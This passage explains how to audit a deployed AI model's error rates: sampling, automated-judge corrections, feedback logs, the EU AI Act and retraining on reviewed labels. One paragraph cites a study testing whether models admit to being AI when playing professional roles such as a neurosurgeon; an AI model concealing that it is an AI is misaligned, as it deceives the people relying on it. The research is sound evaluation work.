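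The estimate depends on drawing the invoices at random. The 600 checks leave 9,400 invoices unexamined, so from the labels alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.65% (if none of those are wrong) to 94.65% (if all of them are). Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, distinguish between these bounds and the much narrower margin that random selection justifies. If the auditors had picked invoices that looked interesting, the weights would be invalid. The firm should also draw invoices individually rather than in batches, because a batch from a single supplier may repeat the same mistake many times.

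Choi and colleagues divide outputs by the model's stated confidence and sample from each band. The scores don't have to be accurate, since they only sort the outputs into groups. Poor sorting makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### How to divide the checks

The invented firm could divide a fixed total of 600 checks between the two routes in several ways. The margins below assume the true error rates of 3.75% and 25%.

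| Division of 600 checks (invented example) | Auto-accepted | Reviewed | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size of each route | 480 | 120 | ±2.1 |
| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 | ±2.0 |
| Best possible | 382 | 218 | ±1.9 |
| Nearly all in the queue | 50 | 550 | ±4.3 |

The best possible division is called Neyman allocation. It makes the number of checks in each route proportional to the route's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the route's error rate and the square root measures how much its cases vary. Routes get more checks if they are large or if their error rate is close to 50%. The firm's 400 and 200 were already nearly ideal, and dividing the checks equally or in proportion to route size would have lost little precision. Putting nearly all of them in the queue, where errors are easiest to find, would make the estimate much less precise. Each auto-accepted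 invoice checked would then represent 160 invoices, so a single extra error would raise the estimated rate by 1.6 points.

Dividing labels equally among groups can make the estimate less accurate when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels divided equally among confidence bands, the root-mean-square error was 4.56 percentage points, because many labels went to bands that held few answers. Dividing the labels in proportion to the size of each band reduced the error to 2.46 points, and the ideal division reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41. Proportional division is therefore a sensible default for a first audit.

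The ideal division requires error rates that the firm doesn't yet know, so it can use last month's or run a pilot. Choi and colleagues check ten cases from each group and divide the remaining labels according to the results. A group with no errors in the pilot would have an estimated variation of zero and get almost no further checks, so they add half an error and half a correct case to each group's pilot counts. Suppose the invented firm's pilot found no errors among ten auto-accepted invoices and three among ten reviewed ones. The adjusted error rates would be 4.5% and 32%, and the firm would end up checking about 382 auto-accepted invoices and 218 reviewed ones, the same as the ideal division.

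Choi and colleagues count each group's pilot cases as known and use the later sample to estimate the rest of the group. The firm should not simply pool the pilot with the later checks, because the pilot's results affected how many later checks each group received, and pooling can bias the estimate.

### When errors are very rare

Suppose a better model leaves only eight errors among the 8,000 auto-accepted invoices. A random sample of 400 will contain none of them about two times in three, and the firm will estimate zero errors. Otherwise, each error found counts as 20, so the firm will estimate at least 20.

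If the auditors find no errors, the usual formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, which overstates the certainty. The firm can instead calculate the highest error rate at which finding no errors would still be plausible. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all find correct outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*. After 400 checks without an error, the firm can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.75% of the auto-accepted invoices, or 60 invoices, are wrong. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

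Small audits of good systems are easy to misread. A random sample of 100 of the 2,702 Bangladeshi register pages that passed the confidence rule would have included none of the 19 faulty pages about half the time, and someone who saw only that result might have called the system perfect.

The firm could pool several months' audits if the model and the mix of invoices have stayed the same. It could also check a larger share of the invoices that seem risky, such as those from new suppliers, and give them smaller weights in the estimate. This finds more errors, but it doesn't lower the upper limit on errors among the other invoices. If the firm used half of its 400 checks on a group of 400 invoices from new suppliers, it would have 200 left for the other 7,600. Even if those 200 checks found no errors, up to about 113 of the 7,600 could be wrong. To lower that limit, the firm would have to check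 more of the ordinary invoices.

### Adding an automated judge

An automated judge can check all 10,000 invoices cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a random sample of human checks to measure the judge's bias and remove it from the estimated error rate, without assuming that the judge is accurate.

Suppose the invented firm's judge marks 6% of all 10,000 outputs wrong. People also check a random 500 of those outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Among those 500, the judge marks 30 (6%) wrong and the people mark 40 (8%). The judge's rate in the sample is therefore 2 points too low, and adding 2 points to its overall rate gives an estimate of 8%.

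The human checks alone would also have given 8%, since 40 is 8% of 500. The judge is useful because it can show whether the sample was typical. Suppose that, by chance, the 500 had contained more errors than usual, and the people had marked 45 as errors and the judge 35. The human checks alone would have given 9%. But the judge's rate would have been 7% in the sample and 6% overall, which suggests the sample was unusually bad. Prediction-powered inference would still have given 8%, by adding the 2-point difference between the human and judge rates in the sample to the judge's overall rate of 6%.

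A judge whose verdicts have little to do with the human ones adds noise instead. A tuned version of the method, often called PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. When the judge has covered far more cases than people have, the best λ is the covariance of the human and automated verdicts divided by the variance of the automated verdicts. In the invented example, this value depends on how many of the judge's 30 outputs are among the 40 that people marked.

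| Invented example: 500 human checks | Better judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that both the judge and the people marked wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Share of verdicts on which they agreed | 96% | 90% |
| Best λ | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Margin with human checks alone | ±2.4 points | ±2.4 points |
| Margin with the original method | ±1.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| Margin with the best λ | ±1.7 points | ±2.3 points |

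Agreement of 90% may sound good, but a judge that never marked anything wrong would agree with the people 92% of the time. A more informative measure is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, which is 0.49 for the better judge and 0.06 for the weaker one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses ρ² to calculate an effective sample size, the number of human checks that would be equally precise without a judge:

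effective sample size = human checks ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − human checks ÷ all cases)]

With the better judge, 500 human checks give an estimate about as precise as 940 would without a judge. With the weaker one, they are equivalent to about 530. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. The firm must also keep the 500 invoices out of any work on the judge. If someone rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing where it disagreed with the human reviewers, the judge will do better on those invoices than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

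### Tests of corrected judges

Researchers have tested these corrections on language-model judges by hiding most of the labels in fully human-labeled data, then comparing the corrected estimates with results from the full set of labels. The corrections usually make the estimates trustworthy but don't always save much human work.

Arawjo's main example uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six language models showed a significant difference (p = 0.00019), even though its agreement with the human raters, a weighted kappa of 0.66, counts as "substantial" on a common scale. A researcher relying on the raw model scores would have reported a false finding. Correcting the scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic made the difference no longer significant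 (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with different random essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, the expected rate at the usual threshold. Adding the model scores made the 30 human scores per topic as informative as about 47 human scores alone.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred each of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. Their 95% intervals contained the true figure 95 to 99% of the time.

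*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the corrections on three newer pairs of models from the same site. In some cases, the 90% intervals around the judges' raw scores never contained the true figure. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave reliable intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original version's were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless at 0.76 to 0.96 wide, because the formula divides by a number that is small when judges are only a little better than chance, as these were.

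Chen and colleagues did not report intervals from the human labels alone. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels they used per pair would give 90% intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide without any judge. The tuned method was the best of those tested, but the judges seem to have saved little or no human work here.

Other tests support this. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none gave more precise corrected estimates than the same number of human labels used directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with a model on MMLU-Pro, and the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. On a benchmark with pictures, it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking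 the answers directly.

Lee and Choi and their colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction for these comparisons, which makes judges look less useful than they would with tuning. But tuning can't make an uninformative judge useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of judges that rate how AI applies to different occupations, found that the untuned method made estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as human labels alone, compared with 0.96 to 1.02 times with tuning. The invented firm should therefore calculate ρ² on its first few hundred human checks before paying to run a judge on every invoice.

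### Reusing last month's checks

Human checks are expensive, so the firm may want to correct next month's verdicts with this month's sample. Prediction-powered inference can then go wrong even if the judge behaves as before. In the invented sample, the better judge caught 25 of 40 errors and wrongly marked 5 of 460 right outputs. If the true error rate fell to 4% next month, this judge would mark about 3.5% of the outputs wrong. Prediction-powered inference would add the 2-point gap from the old sample and give 5.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, using the judge's catch rate of 62.5% and false-alarm rate of 1.1%, would give the correct 4%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

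The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a judge's verdicts for its error rates, relies on those rates staying the same, but they can change with the model being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models made the mistake worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did much better with Qwen's. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

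Diep (2025) had to make the same assumption of shared error rates in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*. The study tested whether 16 models admit to being AI when told to play roles such as a neurosurgeon, and a language model judge classified the 19,200 responses. Its labels matched Diep's blind labels on 168 of 177 texts. Diep calculated how the results would change with different judge error rates, but used the same rates for every model and role. Diep notes that this cannot reveal whether the judge was less accurate for some of them.

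The invented firm can use last month's error rates for a rough check between audits. If it changes the model, it should draw a new sample, because the new model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at detecting.

### When the auditors make mistakes

The estimates so far assume that the auditors are always right. If they instead recognised 95% of the model's errors and wrongly called 2% of its correct outputs errors, they would judge about 9.4% of outputs in the invented month to be wrong, instead of 8.0%. Nearly all of the excess would come from the auto-accepted invoices, where the apparent error rate would rise from 3.75% to 5.5%. In the queue, the auditors' missed errors and false alarms would almost cancel out.

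The Rogan–Gladen formula also works for auditors, and Choi and colleagues show how to apply it to an audit with several groups of cases. Here it gives an error rate of (9.44 − 2) ÷ (95 − 2), or 8.0%. The firm needs to know the auditors' own error rates, which it can estimate by having specialists settle a random set of cases. A larger audit does not reduce the uncertainty in those rates. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study that applies the same correction to random samples from an epidemic, notes that the test's error rates must stay constant. Auditors' error rates may well differ between invoice types, and if they do, the firm should estimate them separately for each type.

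Preventing the most damaging mistakes usually takes less work. If a specialist rechecked the roughly 72 of the 600 invoices on which the auditors and the model disagreed, the false alarms would disappear and the estimate would be 7.6%. The remaining gap would come from errors that the auditors and the model both made, which could be found only by rechecking a random sample of the invoices on which they agreed.

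In some work, no specialist can be certain of the answer either. Epidemiologists have the same problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses. Choi and colleagues point out that the true rate cannot be determined from a single human label per case if nobody knows how reliable the labellers are. The firm would need several labels per case or further assumptions. The most convenient assumption is that labellers make mistakes independently, but it fails if they all misread the same rule.

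Arawjo makes the same point about prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge towards the human labels even when those labels are wrong. Each mistake matters more when there are only a few labels. If the auditors in the invented example wrongly marked five more of the 500 invoices as errors, the estimate would rise from 8% to 9%.

### What a performance report should contain

An honest report on the invented month would give these figures together:

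| Invented report | Estimate | 95% interval or margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error rate, all cases | 8.0% | ±1.9 points | Weighted audit of 600 |
| Model error rate, auto-accepted cases | 3.75% | 2.3% to 6.1% | 400 audited cases |
| Model error rate, reviewed cases | 25% | 19% to 31% | 200 audited cases |
| Residual error rate, all cases | 5.3% | ±1.7 points | Weighted audit of 600 |
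| Catch rate | 60% | 50% to 69% | 100 seeded errors |
| Overcorrection rate | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% | 500 known-right cases |
| Share of cases reviewed | 20% | Exact | Log |
| Correction rate, reviewed cases | 16.5% | Exact | Log |
| Correction rate, all cases | 3.3% | Exact | Log |

The report should include the correction rates because they show how much work the reviewers did, but only alongside the error rates. It should also keep the figures for each route, because an overall rate can hide a change in one route. If the firm knows that some errors cost much more than others, it should also estimate how much money the wrong invoices involve.

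The report should include the model version, the dates and a description of the routing rule. It should also explain how the firm drew the audit sample, what the auditors could see and who settled disagreements. If the firm dropped any sampled invoices, for example because documents were missing, the report should include the number dropped, since those invoices may have a higher error rate than the rest.

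If an automated judge contributed, Arawjo asks for its exact version and instructions, its ρ² with the human labels, the correction used and the effective sample size. Fiedler adds the judge's error rates with their intervals and, when a report compares models, whether the firm measured those rates separately for each. Fiedler also recommends making weaker claims when the judge is poor, and warns against trying several corrections and keeping the most favourable result.

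The report should show how large a change from one month to the next must be before readers take it seriously. If each month's estimate has a margin of error of 1.9 points, the difference between two months has a margin of about 2.7. A fall in the model error rate from 8% to 6% could therefore easily be chance. To detect an improvement of that size reliably, the firm would need a larger audit, or it could run the old and new models on the same audited invoices and compare their errors case by case.

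## Turning logged corrections into changes

An audit measures how often the invented firm's model is wrong, but it doesn't improve the model. The 330 corrections in the month's log might improve it, depending on what the firm does with them. If the firm only stores them, or shows the total on a dashboard that never leads anyone to act, the feedback is open-loop. Each correction fixes one invoice, and the model will make the same mistake on the next invoice like it.

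A firm may act on some corrections and leave the rest in the log, so it helps to count how many get through each stage.

### From a correction to a confirmed fix

| Stage (invented example) | Corrections | Share of previous stage | Share of all 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured in the log | 330 | | 100% |
| Given a reason | 200 | 61% | 61% |
| Adjudicated | 150 | 75% | 45% |
| Assigned, with a chosen remedy | 90 | 60% | 27% |
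| Fix released | 60 | 67% | 18% |
| Confirmed fixed | 40 | 67% | 12% |

The closure rate is the share of corrections that end in a confirmed fix, here 40 of 330, or 12%.

Suppose one of the 330 corrections concerns a stationery supplier. The order is for 200 pens, the invoice bills for four boxes of 50, and the model answers that the two don't match. A reviewer changes the answer to a match. To be useful later, the log entry has to include both documents, both answers and the model version. Without the version, an engineer may not be able to reproduce the mistake.

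The reviewer then picks a reason from a list, such as "different units". Reviewers gave no reason for 130 of the corrections, so someone would have to reopen those documents to work out what went wrong. Making reasons compulsory might lead reviewers to let more errors through, since Beck and colleagues found that people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure. The firm could instead require a reason for a random half of the corrections. This would mean less extra work for reviewers, and the explained corrections would not be only the ones that were easy to explain.

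Next, a second person adjudicates, deciding whether the model was really wrong. In 14 of the 150 adjudicated cases, the model was right and the reviewer's change was unnecessary, so a "fix" based on one of them would introduce an error. The firm leaves another 46 alone because the cause is rare or the remedy would cost too much, and it assigns the other 90 to someone. A closure rate of 100% would be a bad target because the firm has good reason to leave 60 of the 150 cases unfixed.

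*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina et al., 2023) proposes a template for recording these decisions. In each record, developers state whom they asked for feedback and why, what they showed that person, and what the person replied. They then list the changes they considered, the reason for their choice, and its effect on the system's metrics. If they decide to do nothing, they write down why, so that an auditor can tell they considered the feedback rather than forgot it.

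### Why people change outputs

The invented reviewers change an answer only when they think it is wrong. People who edit longer texts have many other reasons for making changes, as two studies at the University of California, Irvine show. Clinicians there use software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note, and they edit the draft before signing it.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 of these clinicians. Only 17 said they edited to protect the accuracy of the record, while 25 mentioned meeting coding, legal and evidentiary standards, 25 mentioned adding the precision their specialty expects, and 26 wanted the note to be more professional or quicker to read. These are counts of clinicians, not edits, so mistakes could still account for most of the edits.

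Some edits corrected serious mistakes, such as a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Other edits changed drafts that were not exactly wrong. An oncologist added details of a consent discussion because billing required them, and a neurosurgeon made sure the note stated how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, since an insurer might otherwise refuse to cover the operation. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, for legal protection in case the diagnosis changed.

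In the other study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians. They grouped the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences and labelled what each unit altered. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Swaps between everyday and medical terms appeared in 7.2%, and changes to how certain a statement sounded in 4.1%.

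The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so these figures do not establish that most edits fix factual errors. A clinician may, for example, add detail to a correct diagnosis for billing. The purpose of an edit is often unclear from its wording. If a clinician changes "due to" to "likely due to", the draft may have overstated what the clinician said, or the clinician may have become more cautious when putting it in writing. Even the content of the edits was hard to classify. The eight coders agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

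Organisations therefore need to sort corrections before counting them as errors or acting on them. A wrong dose is a model error, but leaving out a detail from the patient's chart may not be if the software had no access to the chart. More training would not fix that omission. A clinician's preference for bullet points calls for a personal setting at most. Counting all three as errors would overstate the error rate, which would also rise whenever the hospital hired a clinician who often corrected style.

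### Choosing a remedy

The firm could fix the error in the invented pen invoice in several ways. It could add examples with different units to the next model's training data, which might also help with similar suppliers but takes time and can change other answers. If the model takes written instructions, an engineer could add one to the prompt about converting units. That is quicker, but it may also change answers that were right. A fixed rule that converts boxes to single items before the invoice reaches the model would be more predictable, but it would work only for products whose pack size the firm knows.

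Changing the review threshold for this supplier would give reviewers a chance to catch the model's mistakes but wouldn't fix the model. Sometimes the problem lies with the reviewers. If clerks disagree about whether an invoice two cents over the order counts as a match, the firm should settle the question in its guidance before changing the model.

Barker and colleagues similarly separate changes to the model from changes to what surrounds it, such as the interface, the documentation or the rules on where people may use the model. In one of their examples, developers of a chatbot for asthma patients asked a clinician what it should cover and received a list of questions. They considered training the model on the details, but this gave unstable results, so they added the questions to the chatbot's requirements.

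Barker and colleagues advise developers to test changes one at a time where they can, so they know which one worked, but a single change may not be enough. In a demonstration with a hypothetical regulator, an image recognition model was right on 34% of a set of difficult pictures and needed to exceed 50%. No single change achieved this, but a larger network combined with a different way of preparing the training pictures reached 55%.

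Corrections can also stall between teams. Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, who all expected one person to be responsible for each log. Two thought that person might find it a nuisance to chase colleagues for their parts. One described a product team and a technical team that kept their information in different software. As a result, the technical staff often did not know why they were comparing two versions of a model and even lost track of the versions.

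It is hard to say how often organisations collect feedback and never use it. Barker and colleagues state that developers rarely track and incorporate feedback systematically, but they did not measure this. The 12% closure rate is invented, so it is not a benchmark for real firms.

### Checking that the error has stopped

Once the invented firm has released its fix for the pens, it can run the new version on the original invoice. The new version must get that invoice right, but the fix may work for that invoice and no other, so the firm also needs to test it on new invoices of the same kind.

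The number of correct answers needed to confirm a fix depends on how often the old version made the error. If it got half of such invoices wrong, five correct answers in a row would be convincing, since the old version would do that only 3% of the time. If it got one in ten wrong, the firm would need 29 in a row for similar confidence. Some of the 20 released but unconfirmed fixes may work, and be unconfirmed only because the invoices they apply to rarely arrive.

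After a fix, someone has to check a sample of the affected invoices from every route, along with some that the old version got right, in case the fix introduced new errors. Waiting to see whether reviewers stop making the correction is unreliable. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate would miss both of two remaining errors 16% of the time. The fix may also raise the model's confidence on the affected invoices, so that they no longer enter the review queue, and corrections would then stop even if the errors continued.

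### Measuring the follow-up

The closure rate can rise without any more fixes. If the reviewers in the invented example grew complacent and made 215 changes instead of 330, the same 40 fixes would give a closure rate of 19%. The rate also depends on the denominator, as the correction rate does. A manager could divide the 40 fixes by the 60 released and report 67%. The log also omits errors that no one corrected, which were 500 of the model's 800 that month, so a firm that closed every case in its log might still leave its most common error unfixed.

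Counting repeat errors, meaning mistakes of a kind that the firm had supposedly fixed, is a better way to judge whether fixes work. The count should be compared with the number of opportunities for the error. If reviewers corrected six of the supplier's 30 pen invoices in the month before the fix and two of ten in the month after, the count fell but the rate stayed at 20%. The count also depends on what the firm treats as the same error. A narrow definition, such as "pens in boxes of 50", makes repeats look rare, because the same mistake with boxes of 100 would count as new.

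Time to fix is usually an average over the fixed cases, so it leaves out errors that nobody fixes. The firm could improve its average by fixing only the easy errors. A fairer measure is the share of genuine errors fixed within a set period, say 60 days. Of the 150 adjudicated corrections in the invented month, 136 concerned genuine errors. If all 40 confirmed fixes came within 60 days, the share would be 29%. The firm should also report how much money the errors involved, so that ten trivial fixes do not outweigh one expensive problem left open.

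### When nothing in the system has changed

Suppose the firm had released no fixes, and the correction rate among reviewed invoices still fell from 16.5% one month to 13.6% the next. The model could not have learned from corrections that nobody used, so the drop must have come from the reviewers, the routing, the mix of invoices or chance.

Chance is the easiest explanation to assess. With 2,000 reviewed invoices a month, random variation could easily produce a difference of about two percentage points, so a fall to 15% would need no explanation other than chance, but a fall of 2.9 points probably would. The firm can check whether routing had an effect by comparing the same slice of invoices in both months.

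The remaining explanations are a change in the invoices and a change in the reviewers, which can't be distinguished from the log alone. If a troublesome supplier had left and the share of wrong outputs in the queue had dropped from 25% to 20%, the correction rate would be 13.6%. It would also be 13.6% if the share of wrong outputs had stayed at 25% and the reviewers' catch rate had dropped from 60% to about 48%. Only seeded errors or an audit would show which had happened.

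People can also change what they give the system. Guo and colleagues interviewed some clinicians who had learned to say things aloud so that the software would pick them up, such as naming the arm when a patient pointed to a rash. Guo and colleagues also report that clinicians often use the tool only for the parts of the note where they find it reliable. Either habit would reduce edits even if the software didn't improve, although patients and clinicians might still be better off.

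The diagnosis works only if the system is unchanged. A firm that rents its model from another company may not notice an update. It can check for updates by running the model on the same set of old invoices every month and comparing the answers and confidence scores with the earlier ones.

A partly closed loop also limits how much of a drop in corrections the fixes can explain. If all 60 of the invented firm's released fixes worked, corrections should fall by roughly 60 the next month, from 330 to 270, a rate of 13.5%. The drop may be somewhat larger if the fixes also prevent mistakes that nobody had linked to them. But if corrections fell to 150, the firm should look for another cause before crediting the fixes.

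### How giving feedback affects people's view of a model

Reviewers' impressions are a poor way to judge whether their corrections had any effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 pictures in which a supposed AI had marked human faces. All participants judged whether the marks were right. Some also had to correct them, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause made this more believable. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the marks beforehand, so the corrections had no effect on them.

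The system was wrong on 18 of the 90 pictures for every participant, but its accuracy rose over the rounds for some, fell for others and stayed level for the rest. Whichever pattern they saw, participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. The effects were modest, and the two groups had also been told different things, so the experiment could not separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of what participants had been told.

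*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), by the same researchers, returned to this question. For the face task, they reused data from two of the earlier groups and added two new ones, for 107 people in all. They kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference. Correcting the marks led people to think that the system had changed more for the worse, but its effects on estimated accuracy (p = 0.050) and on trust were not statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless says that feedback lowered both. The earlier result therefore looks less secure, especially since the two experiments share data.

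In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants only saw the results, some corrected the subject, and some also chose the words that best explained it. Giving feedback had no detectable effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a face is either there or not. But the tasks also differed in material and in how long each item took, so subjectivity is only one possible explanation.

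In all of these experiments, people saw trends that did not exist. With accuracy fixed at 80%, participants in the 2026 face task rated the system lower in the last round than in the first, while those who judged the textbook passages rated it higher. Honeycutt and colleagues asked face-task participants who had been promised updates whether the system used their feedback correctly. The average answer was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, which indicates slight agreement.

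The hypothetical firm's task is closer to finding faces, because an invoice either matches its order or does not. Its reviewers might come to underrate the model because they spend all day correcting its mistakes, especially since they see only the doubtful cases. But an easy month might convince them that the model was learning. The firm should tell reviewers which of their corrections led to a change, and base any claim that the model has improved on the checks made after release.

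### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both automation bias and feedback loops, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The invented invoice checker would probably not be one of them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse an output. Awareness is a weak requirement, given how often people in the experiments followed wrong advice. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

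The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article does not require the second check to be blind.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, in its wording of April 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. It is unclear whether this covers a firm that reviews fewer cases whenever corrections fall, which can create a harmful loop even if the model learns nothing. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics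 they used, in the instructions. The article does not specify how to measure accuracy, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, presents monitoring after release as the key to dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for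 public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep an older high-risk system outside these rules by not changing its design significantly, even if many logged corrections showed that it needed a redesign.

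## Retraining a model on reviewed labels

When the hypothetical reviewer accepted the invoice for twelve chairs, the log recorded it as a match. If the firm trains its next model on the log, that model may label the next similar invoice a match too, perhaps with more confidence than before. A reviewer who accepts that label will add another wrong example to the training data for the following model.

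Most of the reviewers' changes work in the opposite direction. After review, 88.5% of the answers in the queue are right, compared with 75% of the model's own answers, so a model trained on the reviewed answers should be better than the old one. The firm needs to know how much the model will improve, and whether it could tell from the log when the improvement had stopped.

### A simple formula for repeated retraining

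As an illustration, suppose the firm retrains its model every month on the final answers from the review queue, and each new model reproduces its labels, mistakes included. If a share *e* of the outputs in the queue is wrong, two kinds of mistake end up in the labels: errors that reviewers missed, and right answers that they needlessly changed. Together they give the next model's error rate:

*e*(next) = (1 − *s*) × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

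The formula assumes yes-or-no answers, so changing a wrong answer always produces the right one. It also assumes that the invoices in the queue stay similar, that the catch rate *s* and overcorrection rate *f* stay the same, and that misses are independent between rounds, so an error that one reviewer missed is as likely as any other to be caught the next time.

| Illustration: *f* = 2% | Error rate, *s* = 60% | Correction rate, *s* = 60% | Error rate, *s* = 20% | Correction rate, *s* = 20% |
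|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25% | 16.5% | 25% | 6.5% |
| After one retraining | 11.5% | 8.7% | 21.5% | 5.9% |
| After two | 6.4% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 5.4% |
| After three | 4.4% | 4.6% | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| Where it settles | 3.2% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 3.6% |

The error rate stops changing when *e*(next) equals *e*, which happens at *e* = *f* ÷ (*s* + *f*). Each retraining multiplies the gap between the error rate and this value by 1 − *s* − *f*. This factor is 0.38 for the attentive reviewers and 0.78 for the inattentive ones, so the inattentive reviewers' model, which also ends up with a higher error rate, improves much more slowly.

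The correction rates at the end are almost the same. In a queue of 2,000 invoices, the attentive reviewers would make about 77 changes and the inattentive ones about 73, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the model with attentive reviewers would be making about 65 errors, and the other about 182. Corrections would also fall month after month in both logs.

At the settling point, reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, so half of their changes are wrong. Retraining lowers the error rate only while *s* × *e* exceeds *f* × (1 − *e*). If the firm bought a better model with an error rate of 2% and retrained it on the attentive reviewers' answers, the rate would rise to about 2.8%. Halving the overcorrection rate to 1% would lower the settling point from 3.2% to 1.6%, while raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would lower it only to 2.4%.

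The firm might also train on the auto-accepted invoices, treating the model's answers as correct. Nobody changes those answers, so *s* and *f* are both zero, and under the formula their error rate stays at 3.75% however often the firm retrains.

### When reviewers keep missing the same errors

Misses are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose reviewers of the invented queue never notice errors on goods priced by the dozen, which account for all 200 missed errors, and catch every other error. The catch rate in the first month is still 60%, and the first retraining still lowers the error rate to 11.5%. But the next model makes the same 200 errors, and reviewers approve them again. The error rate settles at 11.8%, and the correction rate at 3.5%.

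By then reviewers catch only about 15% of the model's errors, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones they can't see. If the firm tested the reviewers with seeded errors from the first model, it would still measure a catch rate of 60%. The firm needs to take its seeded errors from an audit of the current model.

The formula's assumptions are also hard to reconcile. If reviewers missed errors at random, most labels on any common type of invoice would usually be right, and a model trained on enough of them could learn the right answer despite the exceptions. A model reproduces mistakes most readily when they follow a pattern. The formula therefore probably overestimates the effect of scattered mistakes and underestimates the effect of repeated ones.

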